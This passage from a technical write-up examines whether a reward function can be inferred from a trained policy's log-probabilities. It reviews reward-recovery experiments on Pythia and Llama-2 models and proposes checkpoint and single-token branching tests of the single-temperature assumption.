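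Skalse and Abate object that the positive result assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. These objections limit the theorem's use for unrestricted rewards, but not for a problem like Lunar Lander, where the parameter has a clear meaning and the observer knows everything else.

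### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have tested reward inference on language models by training a model on a known reward, inferring a reward from its outputs and comparing the two rewards. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. To infer the reward, they used a maximum-margin method, which doesn't assume a softmax. They trained a linear layer on a model's internal representations to score non-toxic outputs of the trained model above toxic outputs of the original one.

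The recovered rewards matched the toxicity labels of 84.2% of held-out sentences for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. These figures don't measure how closely the recovered rewards matched the sizes of the true rewards. The labels were also used to sort the training pairs, so an ordinary toxicity classifier trained on the same pairs might do as well without revealing anything about what the model had learned from PPO. In a smaller demonstration, where the model completed sentences with a polite or rude adjective, the recovered rewards had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.40 with the true reward.

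Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, eight of these versions classified sentences about equally well but assigned quite different rewards. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers consider this variety useful because it offers a choice of plausible rewards, but it also means that the method doesn't determine how much worse one output is than another.

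Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested a softmax model more directly. They assumed that the trained model was the exact optimum under a KL penalty, which is a softmax relative to the starting model. They trained a network to score one response from the trained model above four from the starting model to the same prompt. With enough data and a flexible network, the best scores equal the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the starting model's, plus a constant for each prompt. The method therefore needs only samples from the two models, and it subtracts the starting model's preferences.

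They applied this to versions of Llama-2-7B trained on five known reward models. The table shows the range of results.

| Comparison with the true reward | Range across five reward models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.81–0.89 |
| Linear correlation (Pearson) | 0.86–0.91 |
| Agreement on which of two responses is better | 83.8–87.8% |
| Overlap between the top 10% of responses | 88.9–93.2% |

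Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but only one reward model reached that rank correlation. They also used PPO to train new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 chose the new models' responses over the originals' in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

This is good evidence that the changes in a model's probabilities contain a lot of information about its reward, but weaker evidence that the same temperature applies to every prompt. If the log-ratio rose by 10 per unit of reward on one prompt and by 20 on another, rankings within each prompt would be perfect and the overall correlation could still be high. Fitting a separate slope for each prompt would reveal the difference. The assumed objective also includes a KL penalty, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models that train without one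 and lose most of their entropy.

### Why rankings and large gaps may survive

The rank correlations are high because training reinforces better actions more on average. With enough updates, the log-probabilities of these actions should rise relative to those of worse actions, even if they rise by the wrong amounts.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose that a state gets $n$ updates of size $\eta$, each using an estimate of the value gap $\Delta$ with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy starts from even odds, the log-ratio has mean $\eta n\Delta$ and standard deviation $\eta\sigma\sqrt n$, so its mean is $\Delta\sqrt n/\sigma$ standard deviations above zero for any step size. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$, the policy ranks the ramps correctly 66% of the time after 4 updates, and the doors 90% of the time after 40. If the ramps differed in value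 by 1, the policy would rank them correctly 98% of the time after 4 updates.

Larger gaps also overcome starting preferences in fewer steps. In the three-action problem, a gap of 0.2 took 21 steps to overcome an eightfold difference in starting probability, while a gap of 1 would take only 5.

So an observer can reasonably trust a strong preference that developed over many visits to a state during training. The argument doesn't cover errors that always push in the same direction, such as the way clipping restrains rare actions, because these don't average out. It also doesn't cover a policy that settles on an action early and stops sampling the better one.

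### Alternatives to a single temperature

For language models, the easiest improvement is to divide by the starting policy's probabilities, as the method in *IR³* does. Raw log-probabilities are a poor substitute, especially because Jin and colleagues found them less informative about correctness after GRPO. But dividing doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the doors and ramps both started at even odds.

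A separate temperature for each state, 0.05 for the doors and 0.5 for the ramps, would give the correct gap of 0.2 in both. An observer who knows the step size and the number of updates can calculate these temperatures. Other observers can't estimate them from behaviour alone, because a state where both choices are common may have a small value gap or may have had little training. If the temperature is unknown and there are two actions, the observer can recover only their ranking. With three or more actions, the observer can also recover the ratios between gaps in the same state, if the policy is a softmax there. Comparing gaps across states requires at least one known gap in each state.

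Saved checkpoints help when a policy reflects outdated values. In the earlier example, a robot could stop for a reward of 0.8 or go on to a second choice. After eight updates the two options were almost equally likely, although going on was already worth 0.98. With a step size of 0.5, the next update adds 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 to the log-ratio in favour of going on. An observer with checkpoints from before and after that update can divide the change by the step size to recover the current gap of 0.18.

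This is harder with a neural network. Adam rescales the gradients, updates at one token affect others, and Yu and Jin's experiments suggest that advantages predict logit changes poorly. Before using checkpoints this way, one would have to calibrate the logit changes on decisions whose values are already known.

If engineers can resume training, they can measure a value gap by adding an extra reward $b$ for choosing the worse ramp and training briefly. The log-ratio moves towards the better ramp if $b$ is below 0.2 and towards the worse one if $b$ is above 0.2. The value gap is the $b$ at which the log-ratio stops moving. The same procedure gives 0.2 for the doors, although their log-ratio is ten times as large, because the direction of a new update depends on current advantages and not on the log-ratio accumulated so far.

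Any entropy bonus has to be off during this measurement. The bonus also pulls the policy towards even odds, so with a coefficient of 0.01, the log-ratio for the doors would stop moving at a payment of 0.16. Sampling noise means each run has to be repeated, so this method suits a few important decisions better than a whole policy.

Observing a policy in several environments can also narrow down its reward. Skalse and Abate cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed this for soft-optimal agents. In the two-room example, one more environment where the action always leads to room A, with a fixed alternative for comparison, would distinguish the two rewards.

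### Branching at a single token

For a language model trained on answers that a program can check, we can estimate action values without assuming any behavioural model. We fix a prompt and the first part of the model's response, then choose two possible next tokens, such as "However" and "So". We add each token separately, let the model finish the response many times, and record how often it reaches the right answer. These success rates estimate the tokens' action values under the current policy.

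The next step is to compare the difference in success rates with the tokens' log-ratio, after subtracting the starting model's log-ratio for the same tokens. If one temperature applies throughout, points from many positions should lie close to a straight line through the origin. Suppose the success rates are 90% and 50% at one position, with a corrected log-ratio of 0.4, and 90% and 80% at another, with a corrected log-ratio of 2. Dividing each difference in success rates by its log-ratio gives implied temperatures of 1 and 0.05, so no single temperature could describe both positions.

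Measuring a large gap takes fairly few completions. With 100 completions for each token, the standard error of the difference between success rates of 90% and 50% is about 6 percentage points. Measuring a small gap takes many more. If both tokens lead to success about 70% of the time, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 4,200 completions for each. It therefore makes sense to start with a modest number of completions at many positions and add more where the result is unclear.

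Researchers should include some unlikely tokens in the pairs they test, because pairs in which both tokens are likely leave out the large log-ratios and can't show whether these correspond to large value gaps. They should also choose the pairs before seeing any success rates. Pairs that turn out to have equal success rates are useful too, because under a single temperature their corrected log-ratios should be near zero. Large values would point to the clip, sampling noise, outdated advantages or the network's shared parameters.

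The method depends on the kind of policy being tested for. Completions from the trained model estimate its own action values, which are the right ones for the fixed point of an entropy bonus. The soft-optimal policy also depends on later entropy, which can be estimated as the total negative log-probability of the remaining tokens, averaged over the same completions. For the target of a KL penalty, the completions should come from the starting model, because the target depends on that model's success rates.

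A trained model can also keep a preference after the reason for it is gone. Suppose "So" used to lead to a mistake that the model couldn't correct, and training made the word unlikely. If the model later learns to notice and correct the mistake, its success rates after the two words become equal, but the log-ratio remains. Running the test on earlier checkpoints would show whether the value gap existed when the model acquired the preference.

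Joselowitz and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues compare rewards for whole outputs, so their experiments can't answer this question about individual tokens. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and errors at many tokens may cancel in the sum. A model could therefore rank whole responses well even if its probabilities at individual decision points were a poor guide to the value of each choice.
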